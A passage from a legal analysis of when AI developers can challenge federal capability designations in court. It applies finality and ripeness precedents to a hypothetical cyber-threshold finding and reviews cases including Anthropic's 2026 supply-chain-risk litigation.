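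States and industry groups challenged the finding before the EPA completed the vehicle standards in spring 2010. Their lead case has a 2009 docket number, so they filed it within weeks of the finding. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the finding and upheld it as neither arbitrary nor capricious. The court dismissed the challenges to two related rules because none of the challengers had standing to bring them.

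A developer can cite this case as an example of a court reviewing a scientific finding that did not directly regulate anyone. It is weaker authority than *Tozzi* because the challengers used the Clean Air Act's own review provision, the main dispute was over whether the finding was lawful, and by 2012 the court also had the vehicle standards before it. The court did not have to resolve a dispute over finality, so its decision sets little precedent on that question.

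Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that the EPA completed its repeal of the finding on 12 February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. The agency now says it never had authority under the Clean Air Act to regulate pollutants that have no direct local or regional effects. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, nonprofit groups and 18 young people sued in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, the day the EPA published the repeal, and 24 states followed in March.

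In April, 24 state attorneys general also asked the EPA to reconsider. Under the APA such a request can make a lawsuit premature, but under the Clean Air Act it does not affect whether the agency's action is final. Six months after the first suits, the court had still not scheduled briefs on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. No later ruling has come to light.

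### The covered frontier model designation on paper

If the NSA Director designated a model as a covered frontier model, the developer would still have the same legal right to release it. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for staying out of its voluntary framework. It also does not protect developers of models below the threshold from enforcement, so on the text of the order, a developer whose model is designated does not lose a safe harbour like the one in *Hawkes*.

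*Flue-Cured* is the government's best precedent. Congress wrote in the 1986 research statute that nothing in it authorised the EPA to carry out a regulatory programme. Section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing, has almost the same form. The government's argument is a little weaker than the EPA's was, because the President can amend an order without Congress.

Section 3(c) also limits only section 3. Under section 5(a), as printed in the Federal Register, the order does not impair agencies' powers under other laws, so Commerce could still use export controls against a covered model. But Commerce would be free to act on the designation or ignore it, and the same freedom made the reports in *Franklin*, *Dalton* and *Flue-Cured* unreviewable.

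The designation could acquire legal effect through a cybersecurity directive. Section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. The directives are meant partly to give agencies, local authorities and critical infrastructure operators access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If a directive required agencies to treat covered models differently from others, a designation would automatically impose duties on those agencies, much as a carcinogen listing did on laboratories. No public directive appears to do this, but a developer's lawyers should check.

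They should also ask for the unpublished framework. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Tozzi* that legal effect depends on an agency's "intention to bind either itself or regulated parties". If the framework requires officials to handle covered models in a particular way, the designation may bind the government even though it doesn't bind the developer.

### Whether the framework is voluntary in name only

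*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, relies on events in the weeks after President Trump signed the order. Ten days after the signing, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release.

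The article argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It offers no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, but the inference is reasonable. The law firm Ropes & Gray had expected something milder. It warned that voluntary frameworks that many companies join tend to become standards of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

It is less clear that a *designation* caused OpenAI to limit its release. The government's withheld messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. They may concern that model or Mythos 5, whose trusted partners Commerce exempted from its licence requirement on 26 June. If they concern GPT-5.6, officials were treating it as covered at about the time they asked OpenAI to hold it back. A challenger would need that kind of evidence to connect the finding to the restriction.

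Even with that evidence, courts applying the APA give informal pressure little weight. In the sprinkler case, the manufacturer had to choose between taking corrective action voluntarily and possibly having to defend itself at a hearing. The D.C. Circuit called that choice a practical consequence rather than a legal one, and repeated the point in *Joshi*. A developer that must choose between a limited launch and the risk of an export-control letter faces a similar choice, although it has more to lose.

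The tobacco companies also argued that the EPA's report was de facto regulation. The Fourth Circuit replied that giving effect to "de facto regulation not authorized by statute" would upset the scheme Congress had created. This reasoning is a problem for an AI developer because Section 3(c) is good evidence both that officials cannot use the framework to force a company to delay a release and that a designation has no such legal effect. The developer might do better to challenge the demand for a delay, if it can get that demand in writing from an official with authority to decide. A letter forbidding release until officials had approved the partners would look much more like the order in *Sackett* than a designation does.

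A developer could also try to prove that officials have made the framework binding in practice. An internal instruction to block covered models from launching without clearance would be strong evidence, because the D.C. Circuit has treated guidance that binds an agency's staff as final. Hylas would let judges rely on a consistent pattern of conduct in some cases, but two companies in one month are weak evidence of such a pattern.

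Courts take informal coercion more seriously under the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court looked at what the commission was doing in practice and held the system unconstitutional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views.

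A developer that sued under the First Amendment might not have to satisfy *Bennett*, because its claim would rest on the Constitution. But it would have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, and a request to delay a model because of its hacking ability looks more like a safety measure. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. A developer with evidence of such a demand would have a far better case.

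Based on the public evidence, a covered frontier model designation probably fails the second condition. This is uncertain mainly because the framework is secret.

### One finding with four different consequences

Suppose the head of a federal agency tests a model and signs a determination that the model has crossed the cyber threshold. The developer thinks the test was flawed. The APA applies, and the agency has finished deciding. The table shows how the second condition would probably apply under four laws.

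| What follows from the finding | Likely result | Closest precedent | Degree of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes it in a report, and nothing else happens | Fails the condition | *Flue-Cured* | Low |
| The developer must file safety documents within 30 days and hold back the release, with penalties of $1 million a day | Meets the condition | *Sackett* | Very low |
| The developer loses a safe harbour from enforcement | Probably meets the condition | *Hawkes* | Low if the safe harbour is in a statute, moderate if it is only agency policy |
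| Another agency must open a proceeding about the model | Probably fails, unless the finding limits what that agency can decide | *Standard Oil*, though the endangerment finding points the other way | High |

If the agency only publishes a report, the developer may still be able to sue a different agency that later relies on it. In that suit, the developer could attack the report as part of the evidence for the later rule. The tobacco companies never challenged the General Services Administration's vehicle rule, but the government acknowledged in its brief that such a challenge might have been unobjectionable. The developer could also sue over the report itself if another regulator had already tied duties to the result.

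When the finding starts a filing duty and a release hold, the government's best reply is that those duties come from the statute. The strength of that reply depends on how Congress words the law. If the duties apply to "any model that the Director determines to be above the threshold", they do not exist until the Director signs, and the finding creates them. If they apply to "any model above the threshold", the developer already had them, and the finding is only a statement of the agency's view, like the Labor Department's letter to Rhea Lana. The developer would then need to show some further effect, such as higher penalties for ignoring an official notice. The example assumes the first wording, so there is little doubt that the finding has legal consequences.

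A developer that loses a safe harbour is in one way better placed to show legal consequences than the peat companies in *Hawkes*, which never had one. A statute might bar civil enforcement over misuse of a model for a year after an evaluation puts the model below the threshold. A new finding that the model is above the threshold would immediately end that protection and expose the developer to new liability. If the protection comes only from an agency's announcement that it does not plan to bring cases, the government can argue that the developer had no binding protection to lose. Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Hawkes* would support that argument, because it treated the binding agreement between the agencies as central.

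The hardest case is a finding that requires another agency to open a proceeding. The developer can point out that the second agency no longer has a choice about whether to begin, and the Sixth Circuit counts binding an agency as a legal consequence. The government can cite *Standard Oil*, in which having to defend a proceeding was not enough. A judge would probably look at how much the finding settles. If the second agency can retest the model and close the case, the finding has had little legal effect on the developer. If the agency must accept the finding and decide only which restrictions to impose, the finding is closer to the greenhouse gas finding, which left the EPA to decide what vehicle standards to set but not whether to set any.

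The developer's case is weaker still if the finding only *allows* the second agency to act. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit refused to review a Transportation Department report that allowed the Department to issue permits to Mexican trucking companies. The Sixth Circuit cited that ruling in *Parsons*, noting that the report had changed nothing in law because the Department could still decide not to issue the permits.

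## Lessons from official designations of companies

A covered frontier model designation has no known legal consequence, but some other official labels immediately change a company's legal position. Financial regulators can designate a large firm for closer supervision. The Defense Department can label a company a Chinese military company or a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of government contracts. The companies in the cases below all sued over the label, without waiting for a fine or a rejected bid.

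### MetLife and the 30-day right to sue

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can decide that an insurer or other non-bank firm is so large or interconnected that its distress could threaten the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm and holds it to stricter standards.

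Under section 5323 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Council must first send the firm a notice of the proposed determination, with reasons, and the firm has 30 days to ask for a hearing. Two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must vote for a final determination. The firm then has 30 days after receiving notice of that determination to sue, in Washington or in the district of its home office. The judge considers only whether the determination was arbitrary and capricious, and must either dismiss the case or order the Council to rescind the designation.

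Congress named the decision that a court may review, so a designated firm does not have to argue that the decision is final under *Bennett*. The statute calls the determination final even though the Council must re-evaluate each designation at least once a year. Congress evidently saw no conflict between regular re-evaluation and early review.

The Council designated the insurer MetLife on 18 December 2014, and MetLife sued on 13 January 2015, a few days before the deadline. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered the Council to rescind the designation. She found that the Council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fall into distress, and had wrongly refused to consider the cost of regulation. The Federal Reserve had not yet adopted the capital rules it was planning for designated insurers, so MetLife had the designation overturned before any of those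 rules applied to it. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018.

MetLife would probably have had a good case for early review under the APA as well, since the designation itself placed the company under a new supervisor. The special provision meant that MetLife didn't have to litigate that question, but it also required the company to prepare a challenge to a long and technical decision within a month.

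### The list of Chinese military companies

Companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies have no comparable provision, so they sue under the APA and the Constitution. Congress plainly expects these suits, since in 2024 it added a rule that lets the Department show classified evidence to the judge alone when a company challenges its listing.

The phone maker Xiaomi brought an early case over a predecessor of the current list. The Department named it on 14 January 2021, and an executive order would bar Americans from buying its shares 60 days later. Xiaomi sued on 29 January. On 12 March, three days before the ban was due to start, Judge Rudolph Contreras temporarily blocked it, mainly because the Department had explained the listing poorly and had little evidence for it. Finality does not appear to have been in dispute. The Department had finished deciding, and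 the ban would take effect on a known date without any further decision about Xiaomi. In May the Department agreed to take the company off the list.

The current list comes from section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. In its 7 August 2026 opinion in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compares a listing to a scarlet letter and observes that Congress has "stacked serious consequences atop designation". The Defense Department may not buy from a listed company, the Department of Homeland Security may not use federal funds to contract with one, and the Department of Energy may not give one grants or loans. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), from next year contractors will also be unable to supply the Pentagon with certain products that include a listed company's goods or services.

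Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, sued in May 2024, about four months after the Department listed it and about two years before the Department's own contract bar took effect in June 2026. During the suit, the Department withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one based on new information, and Hesai amended its complaint to challenge the new listing instead. The company lost in the trial court but won its appeal on 18 August 2026. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Department had denied Hesai due process by finalising the listing without first showing the company the unclassified evidence and letting it respond.

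The government argued that Hesai had sued too soon and that its due process claim was "unripe and unfit for review", because Hesai had not named any contract, grant or loan that it meant to seek and could not get. Garcia replied that "the disqualification from consideration" mattered, not the loss of a particular benefit. He relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices forbidding shops to sell a woman alcohol, and the justices had not asked whether she planned to buy any. The D.C. Circuit left open whether a company could still complain if it had disavowed any interest in government work, or if such work had almost nothing to do with its business.

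The drone maker DJI lost on due process four days earlier, in a case about the same list. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, a company claiming that an official label has denied it due process must show damage to its reputation plus something more, which can be automatic exclusion from a category of government contracts or a stigma so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its trade. Hesai relied on the exclusion, but DJI argued only that the stigma had shut it out, pointing to two large customers that had stopped buying its drones and several states that had banned their agencies from using them. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that DJI had lost some business but by its own account was still the market leader. DJI had mentioned its ineligibility for Pentagon contracts but had not built an argument on it, so the court treated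 that argument as forfeited.

These rulings concern the right to notice, not *Bennett*'s second condition, but they distinguish legal from commercial effects in much the same way. DJI's loss suggests that a developer whose complaint is mostly about customers may also lose. DJI did win on a different point, because the trial judge had wrongly held that the unclassified evidence supported the finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The case went back for further proceedings.

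In June 2026, after the D.C. Circuit had heard argument in the two appeals, the Department published a new annual list that named both companies again and gave new reasons for listing DJI. The court held that neither case was moot on the existing record, because an older listing might still be hurting a company's reputation and the Department might well repeat the challenged conduct.

### Two supply-chain statutes and two lawsuits

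Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began when the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he ended the post with "This decision is final."

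Formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and each led to a different court:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252** lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged this designation, along with the two posts, in a federal trial court in California under the APA and the Constitution.
- **41 U.S.C. 4713**, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from a wider range of technology contracts. Under 41 U.S.C. 1327, a company that has received notice of its exclusion can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains.

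Anthropic could not have combined the two challenges in California. The D.C. Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction under the 2018 law, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March, five days after receiving the notices.

### Social media posts as final agency action

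The California case produced the most detailed ruling so far on finality in a dispute between an AI developer and the US government. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and gave judgment on 27 August. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered separately what officials had posted, ordered and signed.

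Lin held that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was final agency action, even though he had announced it in a social media post. The government conceded that no statute allowed such a ban, and its main argument was that the court should therefore assume Hegseth had not meant it literally. Lin answered that if a lack of authority made an action non-final, courts could never use the APA to stop agencies from exceeding their authority. Hegseth was the head of the Department and had demanded immediate compliance. The Department could also enforce the ban quietly, by declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it.

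Government lawyers had tried to narrow the ban in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. But they would not agree to an injunction against the ban, and told the judge that the Department "will take action as needed". In August, Hegseth still had not withdrawn the post.

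This part of the ruling is generous to challengers. The judge found that the order had legal consequences, largely because of an implied threat, even though both sides agreed it had no basis in law. In the fireworks case, the Fourth Circuit gave more weight to a lack of authority, though that case concerned a junior office and Hegseth had no superior in his department. Another court could follow the Fourth Circuit's approach, since a trial judge's ruling would not bind it.

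Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was harder to classify. The company argued that he had already made the decision and only the paperwork remained, since he had not asked his staff to consider whether to designate it. The government replied that legal consequences followed only from the formal designation a few days later. Lin called the question "a close call" and did not answer it, because the designation was unlawful whichever step counted as final. A developer that sues over an announcement should therefore also challenge the formal document as soon as it exists.

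Lin also had to decide whether other agencies had taken final action when they stopped using Claude. The government described their decisions as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin disagreed about eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, because their orders meant Anthropic could no longer have them as customers or seek their business. For five others, Lin found no completed decision in the record. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access to Claude "until further guidance is received". All thirteen agencies were responding to the same presidential post within days of each other, so Anthropic's success against each one depended on what that agency's staff had written down.

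Anthropic could not challenge the President's own post under the APA. Lin rejected a separate claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, but held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. Those holdings allowed her to stop the agencies from carrying out his instruction. She also set aside Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252, but left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

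### The D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction over the other designation

In Washington the timing problem came from the wording of the review statute. Section 1327 lets the D.C. Circuit review "covered procurement actions", the four ways an agency can exclude a supplier under section 4713. Before using any of them, an agency must determine that the supplier is a risk. This allowed the argument that Anthropic was challenging only the determination and would have to wait until the Department took one of those actions.

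On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit itself questioned whether the petition in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) challenged an action "reviewable at this time", and told both sides to address jurisdiction. It also asked whether the government had "directed or taken specific covered procurement actions" against Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) answers that the Department made the determination and imposed the exclusion at the same time. The notice stated that the Secretary was taking "[a]ll" covered procurement actions, for all of Anthropic's products, "effective immediately". The brief also quotes the government as saying that, as a result, Anthropic could not supply the Department and contractors could not use Anthropic's products on Department work. The Department had already cancelled an agreement worth up to $200 million.

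Anthropic sued early, but in its April order the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable financial harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during an active conflict. The government also suggested that section 1327 did not let the court suspend a designation at all, which the judges did not need to decide.

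Anthropic then filed a second petition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 4 June the company informed the court of the government's decision on reconsidering the determination. On 24 June the court joined the new petition to the original one. The second petition was a sensible precaution because it gave the court a decision to review if a request for reconsideration had made the first petition premature.

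On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, rejected Anthropic's arguments that the exclusion was arbitrary, unauthorised and unconstitutional. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute covers only hostile and deceptive conduct. The majority denied the petitions on their merits instead of dismissing them as premature, which suggests it accepted that Anthropic had challenged a reviewable action.

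On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. No later decision is known. So Anthropic has defeated one designation and remains subject to the other, although Hegseth made both on the same day and over the same dispute.

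### What carries over to a capability finding

Suppose Congress barred federal agencies from buying any model that the NSA Director finds to be above the cyber threshold. The developer could use *Hesai* to argue that it can sue without first bidding for a contract and losing, because the finding alone made it ineligible. It could also claim a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the Director finalised the finding, unless the government gave a specific reason for urgency. If the bar were set to start on a fixed date some months away, Xiaomi's case suggests that a court could act before then.

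None of this helps much with the present designation, because Executive Order 14409 does not make a covered frontier model ineligible for anything. The cases also do not settle whether a finding with no legal consequences can be final. In most of them the consequences were so clear that the government hardly contested finality, and in MetLife's case a statute made the question unnecessary.

The nature of the label also matters. Being called a Chinese military company or a supply-chain risk plainly damages a company's reputation, and the government did not dispute that the listing hurt Hesai's. A finding that a model is exceptionally good at cyberattack may worry some customers but attract others, so a developer that claims a denial of due process would need real evidence that the finding harmed its reputation.

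A company also lasts longer than a model. Hesai and DJI were still on the list when the D.C. Circuit ruled, and each new listing made the dispute more likely to recur. A developer that had retired its model by the time a court ruled could argue that the agency would use the same disputed test on its next model, but it would need evidence, such as a published testing method or a finding about a successor.

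The procedural lessons apply most directly to threshold findings. Officials can base one finding on several statutes, so a developer's lawyers should check the review provision in each for the deadline, which may be 30 or 60 days, and the right court, which may differ. They should not assume that talks with the agency extend the deadline. They should also save officials' social media posts. If an agency head posted that a model had crossed a threshold and that nobody could release it, the developer could cite the California ruling and sue over the post without waiting for a formal order. A post that announced only the score would give the developer much less to challenge.

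## Checking whether the dispute is ripe

A court can decide that a developer's challenge is not ripe and must wait, even if the developer shows that the agency has finished deciding and that its finding has legal consequences. Pierce points out in *Timing of Review* that a challenger has to satisfy the rules on finality, ripeness and internal appeals, so the government can delay review, sometimes for years, by winning on any one of them. The rules overlap a good deal. In *Ticor Title Insurance v. FTC* (1987), three D.C. Circuit judges agreed that a suit was premature, but each relied on a different rule.

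### Two drug and cosmetics cases from 1967

In 1962 Congress required prescription drug makers to print a drug's established name on labels and other printed material, in type at least half as large as the brand name. It wanted doctors and patients to see that many branded drugs were identical to cheaper ones. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs then issued a rule requiring the established name to appear with the brand name *every* time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before the agency had enforced the rule against anyone.

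In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, Harlan (1967), writing for the Supreme Court, asked whether the issues were fit for a court to decide and what hardship the parties would suffer if the court waited. The issue was fit because it turned on what Congress had meant, and the government had not tried to justify the rule with facts. The hardship was clear because a company that obeyed had to replace its labels, advertisements and promotional material and destroy its old stock, while one that refused risked criminal and civil penalties. The government promised during the case to bring only civil actions, but the Court held that this promise could not defeat a suit that was proper when filed.

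Cosmetics makers lost a similar case on the same day. They challenged a rule on colour additives, which the FDA has to certify. The rule let the Commissioner stop certifying a company's additives if the company refused inspectors free access to its facilities, processes and formulas. The companies argued that Congress had always denied the agency this power except for prescription drugs.

In *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, Harlan (1967) accepted that the inspection rule was final and that the companies had raised a legal question, but still found the dispute unripe. Nobody knew whether the Commissioner would ever order an inspection, or why, and the rule's legality depended partly on the agency's enforcement problems and its safeguards for trade secrets. The companies did not have to do anything in the meantime. A company that turned an inspector away would at most lose certification,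 which it could promptly contest within the agency and then in court. The Court let the same companies challenge three other colour-additive rules because those rules immediately affected their daily business.

An AI statute could easily produce the same split. Suppose the statute lets officials demand to inspect a model's weights once it crosses the cyber threshold, but they have not yet done so. Even if a judge accepted that the finding was final, the developer would probably have to wait for the demand. If the statute instead required the developer to move the weights to more secure servers within 60 days, the case would look much more like *Abbott*.

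In *Abbott*, the government also relied on *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). Officials had found probable cause to believe that a product's labelling was misleading, which allowed them to start seizing it. The manufacturer could contest the finding in the seizure cases, so the Supreme Court would not hear a separate suit about it. Harlan agreed with that result because the finding had "no effect in and of itself", but he thought *Ewing* was irrelevant to a rule that a whole industry had to obey. A threshold finding, like the one in *Ewing*, concerns one company's product. If it only lets an agency open a case, *Ewing* is a strong precedent for the government.

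### A forest plan and a rule about park contracts

The Sierra Club sued over the Forest Service's plan for the Wayne National Forest in Ohio, which opened 126,000 acres to possible logging and projected that loggers would cut about 8,000 of them over ten years, mostly by clearcutting. The plan did not itself authorise anyone to cut trees. Before allowing that, the Service had to propose a site, study the environmental effects, hear objections and make a final decision, which opponents could challenge in court.

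In *Ohio Forestry Association, Inc. v. Sierra Club* (Breyer, 1998), the Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club's challenge to a Forest Service plan was unripe. The plan had no "adverse effects of a strictly legal kind", since it did not command anyone, change anyone's licence or expose anyone to liability. It did not force the club to change its behaviour, and the club could attack the plan later when challenging a particular logging project. The club argued that one suit would be cheaper than many, but the Court did not consider that enough. Early review could also have interfered with the Service's efforts to refine the plan, and would have required judges to study a complex technical document without a specific project to focus on.

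The Sierra Club had a better argument but raised it too late. It told the Supreme Court that the plan would immediately allow motorcycles on some trails. The government conceded that such a claim could go ahead at once, but the club's complaint had been about logging. A developer's complaint should therefore list every immediate effect of the finding, however small.

The strictest of the four rulings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Park Hospitality Association v. Department of the Interior* (2003). The National Park Service had issued a rule declaring that its contracts with businesses operating in the parks did not fall under the Contract Disputes Act, which gives government contractors a favourable procedure for resolving disputes. An association of those businesses sued. After two lower courts had ruled on the merits, the Supreme Court raised ripeness itself and asked for further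 briefs on it. A developer therefore cannot assume that ripeness is settled because the government has not mentioned it.

The association's members could carry on business as before. The Park Service did not administer the Contract Disputes Act, so the rule only stated its opinion, and a contract appeals board had kept applying the Act to some park contracts. The association replied that its members needed to know whether the Act applied when they prepared bids. The Court answered that uncertainty about a legal rule is not hardship, because almost any business could price its deals better if courts cleared up its legal doubts. The Court also wanted to consider the question in the context of a particular contract, even though the question was "a purely legal one" and the rule was final.

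That last concession is odd, because the Court itself described the rule as creating no rights or obligations, and it is hard to see how such a rule met *Bennett*'s second condition. A court today might well dismiss such a case for lack of finality without reaching ripeness.

### Which claims are fit for decision

A threshold finding is in one respect riper for review than the rules and the plan in these cases, because it already concerns a particular model. In *Toilet Goods* and *National Park Hospitality*, the Court wanted to see the rule applied to someone before reviewing it. How much this helps depends on what the developer says is wrong with the finding.

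A court needs few further facts to decide a claim that the agency lacked authority. If the developer argues that no statute lets the Director of the NSA decide which private models are dangerous, the judge needs the statutes, the executive order and the finding. But a developer can't make a factual dispute ripe by calling it a dispute about authority. Whether a model is a "frontier" model may depend on how it was trained and what it can do, much as the classification of the fire sprinklers depended partly on facts.

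If the developer claims the tests were unsound, the judge needs the record behind the finding: the test logs, the tools and prompts the evaluators used, the scoring rules, and the agency's explanation of why the score met the threshold. Courts normally review an agency's decision on the record it had at the time, so this claim does not have to wait for future events. The claim is fit for review once the finding is final and the agency can produce the record. A classified benchmark makes the case harder for the developer to argue but does not make it less ripe. The government would probably cite *Ohio Forestry* on the difficulty of technical questions, but the forest plan in that case predicted effects on many parcels of land over many years, while a capability finding mostly reports tests that evaluators have already run.

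A claim about how a future restriction would work may have to wait until officials choose its terms, because a judge would otherwise have to guess at them. For example, after an adverse finding, a developer might fear that officials will limit its launch to a few trusted partners or require a security standard it cannot meet. The developer can still sue over the finding itself. If a judge thinks part of the complaint is premature, the judge can hear the rest, as the courts did with the colour-additive rules.

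Claims about skipped procedures are usually ripe immediately. Breyer noted that when a statute guarantees only a procedure, as the law on environmental impact statements does, a person injured by a breach can complain at once, because "the claim can never get riper". If a statute entitled a developer to comment on a draft finding and the agency signed it without inviting comment, later events would not make the breach clearer. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit likewise heard the company's complaint about missing notice although the company had not named any contract it had lost.

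### What counts as hardship

A developer that must hold back a release has a strong case that the dispute is ripe. The APA does not provide money damages, so the developer could not recover lost sales from the government even if it later won. Compulsory security changes are close to the relabelling in *Abbott*, because the developer has to spend money now or risk a penalty. Reporting duties can count too. In *Toilet Goods*, Harlan's examples of the kinds of burden missing from that case included having to compile "special records". A judge would probably give less weight to a one-page form than to a month of staff time, but the developer does not need to show that compliance would ruin it.

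However, the burden has to come from the law. The government would argue that a developer that gives it early access under Executive Order 14409 has chosen the delay, and nothing in the text of the order contradicts that.

If the finding instead causes only bad publicity, that would probably not be enough to make the dispute ripe. *National Park Hospitality* is a serious obstacle, since the Court there required legal effects or a change in how the challenger runs its business. The developer could cite *Abbott*, where the Court gave weight to the drug industry's dependence on public confidence, and *Toilet Goods*, where it listed "adverse publicity" among the consequences of breaking the other colour-additive rules. But in both cases the publicity would have come with legal sanctions.

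If the same publicity reduces the developer's sales, it might well be enough for standing. Standing and hardship both concern harm to the challenger, but standing requires an actual or imminent injury, while hardship depends on what the challenger would lose by waiting. A company that a restriction targets directly seldom has trouble establishing standing. In a June 2025 case about the EPA, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the government generally may not regulate a business stringently and then treat it as one of the "unaffected bystanders", according to The Washington Times (2025). This reasoning helps a developer that is subject to an order more than one that has only received an embarrassing score.

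### Whether courts can still refuse a case as unripe

Part of the ripeness doctrine comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. The rest is "prudential," meaning that a court has the power to hear the case but thinks it wiser to wait. The Supreme Court cast doubt on the prudential part in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*.

An anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing an Ohio congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. State law made it a crime to knowingly lie about a candidate. After the congressman complained, a panel of the state elections commission found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The billboard's owner, who had received a threatening letter, refused to display the message. The congressman lost the election and withdrew the complaint. The group wanted to make similar statements in future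 and asked a federal court to strike down the law, but the court of appeals held that the suit was not ripe.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) reversed. It found a credible threat of enforcement, partly because of the earlier probable-cause finding, and held that this threat was enough injury for standing. The Court noted that standing and constitutional ripeness were the same question in that case. It said that dismissing the suit on prudential grounds would be "in some tension" with its recent statements that federal courts must decide the cases within their jurisdiction. It did not settle the point, because the group easily satisfied the fitness and hardship requirements.

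The ruling also shows how a preliminary finding can help make a later suit ripe. The probable-cause finding punished nobody, but it made future enforcement more likely. A capability finding could do the same if releasing the model without a licence were an offence. However, the group's suit was about political speech, and the Court relied on the combined threat of agency proceedings and prosecution.

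Courts have kept using both factors. *Prudence or Abdication*, an Illinois Law Review article, proposes abandoning prudential ripeness, but in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still presented fitness and hardship as the governing test. It cited an August 2025 ruling in which a D.C. Circuit panel set aside a preliminary injunction won by a union and others challenging an alleged decision to shut down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The panel held that the challenge was unripe because the exact scope of the shutdown was unclear. According to Law & Crime, it also criticised the challengers for attacking "an abstract decision, inferred from a constellation of discrete actions".

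That criticism could hurt a developer that has no signed finding and tries to prove one from emails and meetings. But the full court vacated the panel's ruling in December 2025, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025) reports. In June 2026 it sent the case back to the trial judge for a limited purpose without deciding the main question, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). No later decision is known.

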